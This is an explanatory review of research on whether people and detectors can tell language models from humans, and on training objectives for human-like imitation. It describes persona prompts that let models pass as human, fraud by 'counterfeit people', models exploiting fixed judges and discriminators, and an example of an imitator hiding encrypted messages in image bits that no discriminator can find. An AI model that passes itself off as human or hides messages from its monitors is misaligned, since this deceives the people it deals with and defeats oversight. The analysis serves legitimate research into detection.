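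The study also included a few live tests in which judges questioned a human and a machine. The judges identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, but could not do the same with Llama 3 70B after the researchers disabled its safeguards. Those safeguards include training to refuse certain requests, and such refusals can reveal that a model is a machine.

### Skilled judges, longer contact and newer models

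Several conditions might make a test harder, but these studies show a clear failure only for speech. None of them tested a well-prompted language model against expert interrogators for several hours, so it is unknown whether such a model would pass that test.

Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples, to sort responses into human and machine. *Can You Spot the Bot?*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's account of an earlier version of the study, reports that the classifier for word associations recognised 91% of the machines' responses, while people recognised 47%. The responses therefore contained differences that people overlooked, which is the best reason to expect skilled judges to do better.

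The classifiers did better partly because they had trained on labelled examples, while most of the human judges had not. In one experiment, the researchers gave people feedback and retrained the classifiers on only as many examples as those people had seen. People then did better than the classifiers at judging colour estimates, but still did worse on object lists and eye movements. Training might therefore help human judges with some tasks, but it would not always make them as accurate as a program.

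General experience with AI has had mixed effects. In the speech test, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time and the least familiar 64%. But Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted accuracy. This difference may be because regular users learn to recognise a chatbot's default manner, which the speech systems largely kept and the persona prompt removed.

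Paying interrogators for correct verdicts might also make them more careful, but Jones and Bergen did not test this. The Finnish participants had only a chance to win one of four €50 gift cards. The earlier experiment with a bonus for correct answers used a very small model and changed several other conditions too, so it is weak evidence about stronger systems.

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, compared with 15 minutes in Jones and Bergen's test, but they were less demanding than that difference suggests. The judges also had to answer someone else's questions during that time, and half of them asked five questions or fewer. A test in which an interrogator spends hours following up on earlier answers would be much harder, and closer to the situations in which passing matters most, such as a fraudster's attempt to win someone's trust.

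None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model tested was ChatGPT 5.2, in the Finnish test. Zhang and colleagues' study came out in October 2026 but tested nothing newer than the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), published the same month, collected its data on GPT-4 in November 2024 and on GPT-5 in September 2025.

Newer models may not automatically do better in text. GPT-5 won a smaller share of its 15-minute games than the older GPT-4.5 did of its five-minute games, and without a persona, GPT-4.5's lead over ELIZA was not statistically significant. The speech results are more likely to be out of date. Li and colleagues finished collecting their judgments in September 2025, and developers could have worked on hesitations, breathing and a less eager manner since then.

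## Seeming human and being like a human

An exact copy of a human witness would win half of its games, but GPT-4.5 won 73% with its persona prompt. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators can't observe human-likeness directly, so they compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and AIs behave. A machine can therefore beat real people by behaving more like the interrogator's idea of a human, or less like the interrogator's idea of an AI.

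The persona prompt probably helped in both ways. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its text. The prompt gives the character's age and interests, and tells the model not to try very hard to convince anyone, never to end a sentence with a full stop, to leave out apostrophes, to keep most replies under five words and not to pretend to know much about the world. Few people write like this all the time, but the style is nearly the opposite of a chatbot's usual one. A judge comparing this character with an adult who types in full sentences can mistake the adult for the machine.

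Suppose that 30% of people use slang in a short chat. Interrogators pick whichever witness uses slang as the human, and toss a coin if both do or neither does. If a machine uses slang in a share *s* of its games and otherwise behaves just as people do, its win rate is

½ + ½(s − 0.3)

A machine that uses slang as often as people do wins 50% of its games, while one that always uses it wins 85%. The second machine is more convincing but easier to recognise. A judge who knew how often people and the machine each use slang would pick the witness without slang as the human, guess at random when both used it, and be right 85% of the time.

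### Reversing the verdicts

The same reasoning applies to GPT-4.5, since reversing the interrogators' verdicts identifies it 73% of the time. This doesn't require reading the conversations, only knowing that interrogators tend to be wrong about this machine. A few games with the answers revealed would be enough to learn that. If the games are independent, about 95% of samples of 11 games will contain more wrong verdicts than right ones.

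For any win rate *w*, someone who knows whether to keep or reverse the verdicts will be right with probability

½ + |w − ½|

A system trained to raise its win rate, *w*, becomes harder to identify until *w* reaches 50%, and easier to identify after that. If it won every game, reversing the judge's verdicts would identify it every time.

In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the persona prompt made Llama harder to distinguish from a human but GPT-4.5 easier. Llama's win rate rose from 38% to 56%, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.5's rose from 36% to 73%, which is further from 50%, so the interrogators' verdicts gave more information about which witness was GPT-4.5 when it had the persona.

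Jones and Bergen consider the objection that a model judged human more often than real people are has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also differ in how human they seem. If two humans competed as witnesses, one might do better because of their personality or writing style. People told to play an introverted 19-year-old might also have done as well as GPT-4.5.

This reply limits what we can conclude from the reversed verdicts. GPT-4.5 differed from the human witnesses as a group, but some individual witnesses might also win 73% of their games. We can't tell how many from this experiment, because every game paired a human with a machine. Still, a system that always behaves like one of the most convincing people in a group is distinguishable from a random member of that group.

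A win rate of 50% doesn't prove indistinguishability either, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. In the Finnish test, Segersven and Henttonen found an identification ratio of −0.02 across all 178 question-by-question verdicts, where 0 is chance. But verdicts based on language were more often wrong than right, and the reverse was true of the rest. Reversing only the verdicts based on language would have raised the ratio to about 0.20. That figure is probably too optimistic, because the rule was chosen after seeing the results, but it shows how an average near zero can hide useful information.

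### What the text contains and what judges notice

Judges may fail to tell a machine from a human because the machine's text contains no sign of its origin, or because they miss signs that are there. Qiwei Zhao and colleagues measured these two possibilities separately in *Beyond pass or fail*.

The researchers used the Strange Stories test, in which people read short accounts of social situations, such as a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and explain what a character is thinking or doing. They paired human answers with answers from GPT-4 or GPT-5 to the same story, keeping only correct answers so that judges could not identify the source from its mistakes. Each of 3,824 participants saw one story and one pair of answers. Some had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as judges, each on pairs that included its own answers.

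The researchers trained a simple classifier on 12 features of the text, including length, typos, punctuation and repetition. It separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%, so GPT-5's answers were closer to human ones but still easy to distinguish.

The researchers measured the judges' performance with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a habit of choosing one position. The *hit rate* is how often judges choose the first answer when it is the correct choice, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often they choose it when it is not. Then

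d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. A judge who guesses has a d′ of 0, and a judge who is wrong more often than right has a negative d′. A judge with no preference for either position is right about 71% of the time at a d′ of 1.10, and about 55% of the time at 0.27.

| Judge | Task | d′, GPT-4's answers | d′, GPT-5's answers |
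|---|---|---|---|
| People | Pick the human's answer | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| People | Pick the AI's answer | 1.36 | 0.77 |
| The model that wrote the AI answers | Pick the human's answer | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| The model that wrote the AI answers | Pick the AI's answer | 0.79 | 2.09 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling the human's answer from GPT-5's, although a classifier could separate the same answers over 90% of the time. GPT-5 used the differences far better than people did, with d′ scores of about 2. These scores are closer to perfect than they look, because the researchers calculated d′ from eight verdicts per pair and task, with a correction that limits it to about 2.56.

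People also did better when asked to pick the AI's answer than when asked to pick the human's, although picking one also identifies the other. This fits Jones and Bergen's explanation. People apparently have one idea of a human and another of an AI, and the question they are asked affects which idea they use.

GPT-4's score of −1.11 is a clear example of verdicts that are informative but reversed. Its own answers were usually longer than the human ones, and it tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to identify the AI's or the human's. This helped it in the first task and misled it in the second. Reversing its choices in the human task would have made it about as good a judge as the human participants.

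The classifier had the advantage of labelled examples, while each participant judged a single pair without practice. GPT-5 had no labelled examples either, but it may have had an advantage in recognising its own writing. The models also had no instructions to imitate people, so the experiment doesn't show how detectable a machine that imitates people well would be in a conversation.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, an earlier version of the study of six tasks by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, also reports how often judges recognised human responses, which lets readers calculate the distinguishing advantage. The classifier figures for object lists and eye movements come from a news report on the published study, Antipov (2026), *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*.

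| Task | People's advantage | Trained classifier's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Conversations | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Lists of objects in a picture | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Eye movements | 0.13 | 0.59 |

In the conversation task, the classifier had the larger advantage even though it saw only single sentences while people read whole conversations. BlenderBot, an older chatbot, is the clearest example. Judges labelled its conversations with another AI as human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people, but the classifier recognised BlenderBot more easily than any other chatbot in the study. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people attend to the meaning of the whole conversation rather than the statistics of single sentences.

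The classifiers had partly learned patterns specific to the systems they were trained on. Tested on other systems, they still beat people at captions and word associations, but did slightly worse than people at conversations.

### Why tests of AI judges conflict

Hager and colleagues gave AI judges 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, in which machines posed as humans. Each pair had one human witness and one machine, and the judges had to pick the human. The interrogators in the original games had been right about 55% of these pairs.

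The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates how likely a language model would be to produce a piece of text. It was right 89% of the time when it saw only the witnesses' messages. The language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 also beat the human interrogators, but the persona prompt badly affected both:

| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona | All pairs |
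|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% | 76% |
| Original interrogators | 69% | 40% | 55% |

GPTZero did about equally well with and without the persona, so the conversations in which the persona fooled most interrogators still contained plenty of evidence that a machine had taken part. Reversing the interrogators' verdicts on these conversations would have given the correct answer 60% of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

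GPTZero was right about only 59% of the pairs with ELIZA, while both language models identified ELIZA every time. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, doesn't produce text with the same statistical patterns as a language model, even when its replies are obviously mechanical.

These results seem to contradict those of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, in which people and language models judged one another after three-minute group chats. The people had an accuracy of 0.72. The AI judges had an accuracy of only 0.47, mainly because they labelled too many machines as human. But the AI judges were fairly small open models, and the machines were easy for people to spot. People wrote an average of 5.3 words per message, while the machines wrote more than three times as many.

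More capable judges are more accurate. On the same pairs from Jones and Bergen's games, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 40% of the time, GPT-4 48% and GPT-5.5 76%. GPT-4's poor results as a judge in earlier experiments are therefore a bad guide to how well newer models judge. Larger size and more reasoning effort usually improve accuracy too, but not always. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse at its highest reasoning setting (58%) than with no reasoning (63%).

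Examples can also make a poor judge useful. Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged conversations badly without an example, but recognised 59% of human participants and 56% of machines after seeing one labelled conversation. Hager and colleagues trained a small language model on labelled pairs, and it reached 78%, matching Claude Opus 4.6.

Some results are hard to compare because they omit how often judges mistook humans for AI. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. A judge who called nearly everyone human would get such a result.

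The newest judges' high scores also call for caution, because these judges came out after GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 and their training data may have included text from those models. Hager and colleagues' results don't show whether a judge from 2026 could recognise a machine from 2026, or a machine with a different persona.

### Clues that go out of date

Before these tests, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023, cited in *Beyond pass or fail*) described people's rules of thumb for recognising AI-written language as flawed. The newer experiments show that a rule can also be sound at first and later stop working.

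The best example is length, which was the strongest sign that GPT-4 had written an answer to the Strange Stories. People correctly treated longer answers as machine-written. GPT-5's answers no longer differed from human ones in length, but people still gave length substantial weight. They made little use of denser punctuation and the lack of typos, which had become better clues.

Whether a clue works also depends on the machine's instructions. People in the Turing Hotel made about twice as many spelling mistakes as the machines, although one of the four models came close to the human rate. Careless typing was therefore reasonable evidence of a human there, but it is much weaker evidence when a prompt tells a model to leave out apostrophes and full stops. The same goes for short messages, since the persona prompt asks for replies of under five words.

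Experience with AI seems to teach people more about what an AI is like than about what a human is like. In Zhao's experiment, frequent chatbot users were better than others at picking GPT-5's answer, but not at picking the human's. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 33 AI experts also recognised more of the machines' responses than other judges did, but no more of the human ones.

Judges' explanations are only a partial guide to the clues they use. GPT-5 described detailed and analytical answers as signs of an AI, but when judging, it treated both qualities as signs of a human. It was much better at identifying which features affected its choices than whether they made an answer seem more or less human. A developer who asked it how to make text seem more human could therefore get advice that made the text seem less human to GPT-5 itself.

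Because a verdict depends on judges' expectations, a machine's win rate can change even if the machine and the humans it is compared with stay the same. Jones and Bergen expect results to shift quickly for this reason. If interrogators learned to associate slang and very short replies with AI, GPT-4.5's win rate could fall from 73% to well below 50%, even though the model was as similar to people as before.

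### When being taken for human is enough

For some purposes, such as answering customers' short questions, it is enough that the customers accept the machine as a person, even if a classifier could recognise it as a machine. Jones and Bergen's idea of substitutability concerns this kind of case.

The same is true of fraud. Jones and Bergen call systems that can convincingly imitate humans "counterfeit people", and argue that the worst harms are likely when people don't know they are dealing with an AI. Anyone estimating this danger should study the verdicts of likely victims, since relying on the best possible judge would make the machine look less dangerous than it is. Even a win rate may understate the danger, because interrogators know that one witness is a machine and most victims of fraud have no such warning.

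A fraudster may benefit from a machine with a win rate above 50%, meaning one that seems more human than people do. A real stranger's awkward or overly formal message can arouse suspicion, and a machine that avoids such mistakes may win trust more often.

However, people's acceptance of a machine as human may not last, because they can learn new clues, and a website can run a detector on every account even if its users never do. If the machine exaggerates a few supposedly human traits, the website can look for that consistent pattern. A developer who only needs customers not to notice the machine also gains little by making it more convincing than a typical person.

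For other purposes, convincing an interrogator is not enough. Suppose a researcher wants to predict a survey's results by simulating 1,000 members of the public, and uses the character with the highest win rate for all of them. Each simulated person might convince an interrogator, but the group would lack the variety of ages, opinions and ways of speaking that the survey was meant to measure. The researcher needs each answer to be about as common in the simulation as in the real population, which an interrogator can't establish by judging a single conversation.

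## Ways to turn human-likeness into a training objective

Researchers have used four main kinds of objective to train machines to behave like people: predicting what people say, fooling a trained discriminator, winning a judge's verdict, and scoring well on a list of human-like traits. In theory, a machine can get the best score on the first two only by behaving exactly as people do. On the last two, it can score higher by exaggerating human-like traits.

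As before, P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that a person and the machine produce the output x, and log is the natural logarithm.

### Predicting what people say

Prediction is the most common of these objectives. Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that much of machine learning already imitates people, since translation systems learn to copy human translators and image-recognition systems learn to copy human labellers.

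For a language model, one training step starts with a real conversation, cut off just before a word that a person wrote. The model gives a probability to every word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters so that the word the person actually wrote becomes slightly more probable, at the expense of the others. Multiplying the probabilities of successive words gives Q(x) for a whole message. The objective is to maximise the average log probability of what people really say:

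Σ P(x) log Q(x)

Maximising this sum is equivalent to minimising the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the human distribution to the model's:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The divergence equals Σ P(x) log P(x) minus the first sum. Training can't change Σ P(x) log P(x), which depends only on people, so raising the log probability always lowers the divergence.

Suppose again that 30% of people use slang in a short chat. A model that uses slang 30% of the time has an average log probability of −0.61, the highest possible. A model that uses it 90% of the time scores −1.64, and the score falls without limit as the rate approaches 100%, because the model then gives almost no probability to chats without slang, which are 70% of the human chats. The win rate was highest for a machine that always used slang.

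With a perfect score, the divergence is zero and P and Q are identical, so no judge has any distinguishing advantage. A nearly perfect score also guarantees that every judge's advantage is small, because it cannot exceed √(KL/2). If the divergence is 0.02, even the best judge has an advantage of at most 0.1.

Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a related result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* for judges of limited size that examine a fixed number of words at a time. If a recurrent neural network (an older design than today's language models) has a suitably chosen size and predicts the next word as well as any network of that size can, these judges can barely distinguish its text from its training text. Training requires no information about how the judges distinguish texts. However, the theorem assumes that training finds the best network of a given size, and its bound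 on running time grows exponentially with the number of words the judges examine.

Log probability is hard to interpret in practice because nobody knows the best possible value for human conversation. A low score may mean that the model is poor or that people are hard to predict.

### Fooling a trained discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. The discriminator D receives an output x and estimates the probability, D(x), that it is real. The imitator tries to make the discriminator wrong:

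min over Q, max over D: Σ P(x) log D(x) + Σ Q(x) log(1 − D(x))

In each training step, the program first runs the discriminator on a batch of human outputs and a batch of the imitator's, and adjusts the discriminator to assign the human outputs a higher probability of being human. The imitator then produces a new batch, and the program adjusts the imitator so that the discriminator rates such outputs as more likely to be human.

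To find the best possible discriminator, consider one output x at a time. Its contribution to the total is P(x) log D(x) + Q(x) log(1 − D(x)), which is largest when

D*(x) = P(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)]

If the imitator always uses slang and 30% of people do, the best discriminator gives a message with slang a 23% chance (0.3/1.3) of being human. Exaggeration therefore counts against the imitator once the discriminator has learned how common slang is in both groups.

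Putting D* back into the formula shows what the imitator is minimising:

−log 4 + 2 JSD(P, Q)

JSD is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

This divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical, and it never exceeds log 2. With a perfect imitator, the best discriminator assigns every output a ½ probability of being human.

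The proof requires a discriminator with unlimited capacity that is trained to its optimum after every change to the imitator. Real training only approximates this, so when a real discriminator outputs ½, a stronger one might still distinguish the imitator's output from a human's. Goodfellow and colleagues also warn that the imitator may collapse into producing a narrow range of outputs if it trains for too long without an update to the discriminator.

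### Sudoku, hidden messages and grammar

Two examples in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article on an AI alignment wiki, show why the discriminator's limits matter. In the first, the people being imitated always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive, but the imitator can't. Checking a completed grid is much easier than solving a puzzle, so even a fairly simple discriminator can identify the imitator by its mistakes. The developers can then see from the imitator's low score that it is failing.

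Suppose people send photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator sends similar photographs with hidden messages in them. Taylor and colleagues describe a way to hide the messages that no practical discriminator could detect. The imitator encrypts its message with a public key and writes it into the picture's lowest-order bits, which normally look random and affect the colours too little for anyone to see. Without the private key, the discriminator can't distinguish the encrypted message from ordinary noise, even if it is more intelligent than the imitator. The imitator doesn't need hidden messages to fool the discriminator, but the objective does nothing to discourage them.

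A discriminator can also miss obvious differences. Taylor and colleagues imagine one that understands grammar but not content. An imitator trained against it will learn to write grammatical answers, whether or not they are correct.

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trained a companion chatbot using rewards from a second model, which judged whether a person or a machine had written a reply. When this judge was trained on replies without the preceding conversation, it relied too much on style, and the chatbot learned to write replies that sounded human but didn't fit the conversation. The researchers therefore added examples to the judge's training data in which a machine had written only the last reply, and others in which they had swapped the user's last message with one from a different conversation.

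Prediction avoids the hidden-message problem because nobody has to recognise the message. The lowest-order bits of people's photographs are close to random, so a good predictor must spread its probability over all the patterns they could form. An imitator that always hides a message concentrates its probability on the relatively few patterns that encode one. Real photographs almost never contain those patterns, so the imitator assigns real photographs a very low log probability.

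This protection is weaker for rare messages. An imitator that hides a message in a share h of its pictures, and otherwise matches people, loses about −log(1 − h) per picture. The loss is 0.69 if half the pictures contain a message but only 0.001 if one in 1,000 does, and imperfect training might not remove a loss that small. The protection also depends on the imitator sampling its pictures from the same probabilities that the training program scored.

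But prediction requires a machine that can calculate the probability of any output, which can be much harder than producing one. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that states a large number and then its prime factors. An author can write it easily by choosing two primes and multiplying them. A model that predicts one word at a time has to factor the large number, which is probably infeasible if the primes are large enough. A discriminator only has to multiply the factors to check them, so it could be used to train an imitator that chooses the primes first. Arbital notes that there is no general guarantee that an efficient imitator can be turned into an efficient predictor.

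### Prediction with hidden reasoning

A language model can partly avoid this limit by reasoning privately before it replies, but its exact probability of giving a reply then depends on every line of reasoning it might have followed. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) instead maximise a lower bound on the log of that probability. The model generates some reasoning, z, and training raises the average of log Q(x | z), the log probability of the person's real reply, x, given that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the real reply more probable therefore becomes more common.

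Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on everyday dialogues written by people. Two annotators then compared model replies with the human ones in 100 conversations and chose the more natural and appropriate. The original model won 36.5% of the time. Ordinary prediction training raised this to 47.25%, and training with hidden reasoning raised it to 49.75%. The last two figures are too close to show that reasoning helped, but both clearly improve on the original. The annotators were not asked which reply came from a human, so this was not quite a Turing test.

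### Training against a discriminator

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, trained a model called UserLM-2.0 to play the user in conversations with chatbots, so that developers can test the chatbots. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict people's messages in real chatbot conversations. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The reward combined the output of a discriminator, a model trained to tell real conversations from simulated ones, with scores for conveying an assigned task and for ending the conversation at the right time. The researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on real conversations and new simulated ones.

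They also tried other ways to reward natural behaviour. The table shows how often each version's conversations fooled at least one of three detectors. It also shows the average probability that a detector trained to recognise that version gave to its conversations being real.

| Training | Fooled at least one detector | Average probability from its own detector |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 68.2% | 25.3% |
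| Reinforcement learning, no naturalness reward | 42.0% | 6.6% |
| Fixed discriminator | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Language-model judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 1.0% |
| Language-model judge, comparison with a real user | 24.5% | 1.0% |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 71.8% | 9.4% |
| Real users | 100% | 96.4% |

The fixed discriminator and the language-model judges gave worse results than no naturalness reward. With the fixed discriminator, the model converged on a narrow range of message lengths and numbers of turns that the discriminator reliably misclassified as human. Retraining the discriminator largely prevented this.

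However, a detector trained on UserLM-2.0 recognised that model more easily than a detector trained on the prediction-only version recognised the prediction-only version. Reinforcement learning made the model better at its tasks, raising the share of each task it conveyed from 76% to 88%, but it also left more signs of machine writing that a specialised detector could find. The retrained discriminator limited this damage but did not bring the model closer to real users than prediction training had.

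### Rewarding a judge's verdict

A developer can also use a judge's verdict directly as the reward. If J(x) is the probability that the judge calls the output x human, the objective is to maximise

Σ Q(x) J(x)

In each training step, the machine writes several replies, the judge gives a verdict on each, and the program makes the favoured replies more probable. A perfect score means that the judge always answers "human". P and Q can still differ, and P doesn't appear in the formula.

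If the judge's standards stay fixed, the machine can get the highest score by producing only the outputs that the judge finds most human. A judge who associates slang with people will therefore train the machine to use it all the time. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) considers a better-informed judge, who knows exactly how common each output is among people and prefers the more common ones. The problem remains, because the machine's best strategy is to give the single most likely output every time, which in this example means never using slang.

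Huszár's remedy is to reward variety too, which turns the objective into minimising KL(Q‖P), the KL divergence in the opposite direction. This divergence is zero only when the machine matches people, but when an exact match is impossible, minimising it leads to different mistakes than ordinary prediction does. The objective is also hard to use because it requires the human probability of everything the machine might produce.

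Collecting human verdicts throughout training is slow and expensive, and a machine may learn to exploit the judges' mistakes. Researchers often use a language model as the judge instead. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained Qwen3-8B to write as particular people would in chats and Reddit discussions. A much larger model read a person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one generated. It gave a score s from 1, if the real reply seemed more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the generated one did. The reward was

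r = (min{s, 5} − 1) / 6

The cap at 5 removes any reward for seeming much more human than the real person, which happened in early experiments. But 4 is the neutral score, so the machine still gains by seeming slightly more human than the person it imitates.

The researchers then asked 360 people to pick the real reply, collecting 600 judgments for each model in each setting:

| Training | Win rate, chat | Win rate, Reddit |
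|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 49% | 41% |
| Reward for similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Reward for the judge's verdict | 57% | 50% |

Wang and colleagues count the 57% as an improvement, and it does show that the replies became more convincing. But people preferred the machine's replies more often than they would have by guessing (95% confidence interval 52% to 62%). The other two models were closer to 50%. On Reddit, training with the judge's verdict raised the model from 41% to 50%, which is a better sign of closer imitation, although the similarity reward did about as well.

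Gandhi and colleagues got much worse results when they trained models on a judge's scores for how closely and completely a reply matched the real one. The models learned to write long, overly accommodating answers and won none of their comparisons with real replies. The average log probability they gave to real replies also fell from −3.56 to −4.4, or to −10.2 with hidden reasoning.

These experiments don't settle whether prediction or a judge works better. Gandhi and colleagues used a judge with only 3 billion parameters, and found that a stronger model was harder to exploit in the same ways. Wang and colleagues used a judge with 397 billion parameters and also penalised replies of unusual length. Wang and colleagues' version of prediction with hidden reasoning scored worse than the judge's reward, but it left out the part of Gandhi and colleagues' method that trains the model directly on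 people's replies, and it wasn't tested with human judges.

### Scoring a list of traits

In *HAL*, Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026) tried to make the reward easier to inspect by building it from named traits. They started with Jones and Bergen's Turing test transcripts and kept the 557 games in which both conversations had at least 50 words. The interrogators' explanations were often wrong, so the researchers asked GPT-5 to pick the human in each game and give its reasons. It was right 65% of the time. They grouped its reasons and merged those that overlapped, which left 32 statements about how people converse.

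GPT-5 then rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on every statement. A simple statistical model learned how much weight to give each rating when predicting whether the witness was human. It was right 77% of the time, and almost as often with only the 16 most heavily weighted traits. The final score is

S = Σ wᵢaᵢ + b

where aᵢ is the rating for trait i, wᵢ is its weight, and b is a constant. Some of the weights are surprising:

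| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brief, casual replies | 1.37 |
| Small typos and uneven punctuation | 0.71 |
| Lowercase texting style | 0.47 |
| Slang and abbreviations | −0.22 |
| Niche cultural references | −0.50 |
| Natural, idiomatic phrasing | −0.73 |

All 16 statements were supposed to describe people, but nine received negative weights. Each weight shows what a trait adds once the others are known, so it is hard to interpret alone. Another likely reason for the negative weights is that many of the machines were prompted to use slang as part of a persona, which made slang a poor sign of a human in these games.

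The training examples came from 12,600 dialogues that eight language models wrote while playing invented medical patients. GPT-5 rated the dialogues, and the researchers formed 7,175 pairs with clearly different scores. A training step makes the higher-scoring dialogue in a pair more probable relative to the other. Human conversations determined the weights, but the models learned only from machine-written dialogues.

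A perfect score is about 12, which requires a 5 on every trait with a positive weight and a 1 on every trait with a negative weight. Real conversations in a separate medical study averaged only −1.66, so the objective still rewards exaggeration well after the machine has passed the human average. Traits that aren't on the list don't affect the score.

Training raised the scores of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-14B, the biggest change was towards brief, casual replies, the trait with the largest weight. Its dialogues also became more like one another on several traits. The list of traits made these changes easy to see, an advantage over a discriminator that gives only a single number.

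In the human evaluation, 69 people played doctors, chatted with two simulated patients at a time, and chose the more human-like one. Across 326 comparisons, the trained Qwen model won 62% of its comparisons, the original version 54%, and GPT-4o-mini 34%. Each rate combines a model's results against the other two, and only 108 comparisons were between the two Qwen models. No real person played a patient, so the experiment shows that the training made the model somewhat more convincing, but not whether it became harder to distinguish from a human.

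## When exact imitation is impossible

An exact copy scores best under both prediction and adversarial training, but many machines cannot become exact copies. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a "copycat", a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. The appeal is that it would never do anything its user wouldn't. Christiano finds the idea more sensible than it first appears, but seriously flawed. He expects most realistic systems to fall short of an exact copy in any rich domain, because a machine can be far better than people at some things and still unable to match them at others.

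### Stacking blocks

Suppose a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The other 5% of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail in almost exactly the way the person does. People want the robot to stack the blocks slowly every time.

Christiano argues that under many natural definitions of the "best" imitation, the robot should instead fail every time. The table shows the calculations for three robots, assuming their failures are identical to the person's. P is the person's distribution and Q is the robot's. A lower number means a closer match in every row except the top one.

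| Measure of closeness | Never fails | Fails 5% of the time | Always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing what the person does | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |
| KL(Q‖P), from robot to person | Infinite | Infinite | 3.00 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Total variation distance | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| KL(P‖Q), from person to robot | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The robot and the person can match only when both fail, so a match is most likely if the robot always fails. KL(Q‖P) is infinite if the robot ever does something the person never does, such as stacking the blocks slowly. If the robot always fails, the divergence is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which adversarial training minimises in theory, falls steadily as the robot fails more often.

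The total variation distance, which is the best judge's distinguishing advantage, is the same for every robot failure rate of 5% or more. When the robot fails more often, the judge sees fewer slow successes, which are proof of a robot, but each failure becomes stronger evidence of a robot. These effects cancel out, so the best judge correctly identifies about 97.5% of single attempts at any of these failure rates.

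KL(P‖Q), the divergence that ordinary prediction training minimises, is infinite because the robot never stacks the blocks in three seconds. If the robot could do so in 1% of its attempts, the divergence would be finite, but it would still be lower for a robot that usually fails than for one that usually succeeds slowly. It would be about 4.18 if the robot failed the other 99% of the time, and about 4.33 if it failed 5% of the time and stacked the blocks slowly the other 94%.

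A robot that stacks the blocks slowly every time gets the worst possible score on all of these measures, because it never does what the person does. The copycat's guarantee has the same defect, because a robot that never did anything the person wouldn't do could only fail to stack the blocks.

### How the distance decides the behaviour

The choice of distance matters much more when the imitator cannot closely match its target. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two KL divergences push a model in almost the same direction when it is already close to its target. The word "human-like" gives no reason to prefer one distance to another.

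No distance is best in every case. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes an expert who steers around a tree, half the time to the left and half the time to the right. The learner can only steer in one general direction, with a fixed amount of variation. Minimising KL(P‖Q) makes it try to cover both routes, so it aims between them and often hits the tree. Minimising KL(Q‖P) makes it pick one side, which avoids the tree, but KL(Q‖P) is also one of the divergences that make the block-stacking robot fail every time.

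The choice also affects language models. Zucchet and Linderman prove that when prediction training has converged, the model's average entropy (a measure of how random its choices are) equals the entropy of its target plus the remaining KL divergence. A model that can't fully match people's writing therefore ends up more random than they are. Training with the reverse divergence usually makes a model less random than its target. One developer's imperfect imitation might ramble where another's repeated itself, and both developers could say that they had trained their model to be as human-like as possible. (The proof assumes the kind of output layer that language models have, so it doesn't cover the robot.)

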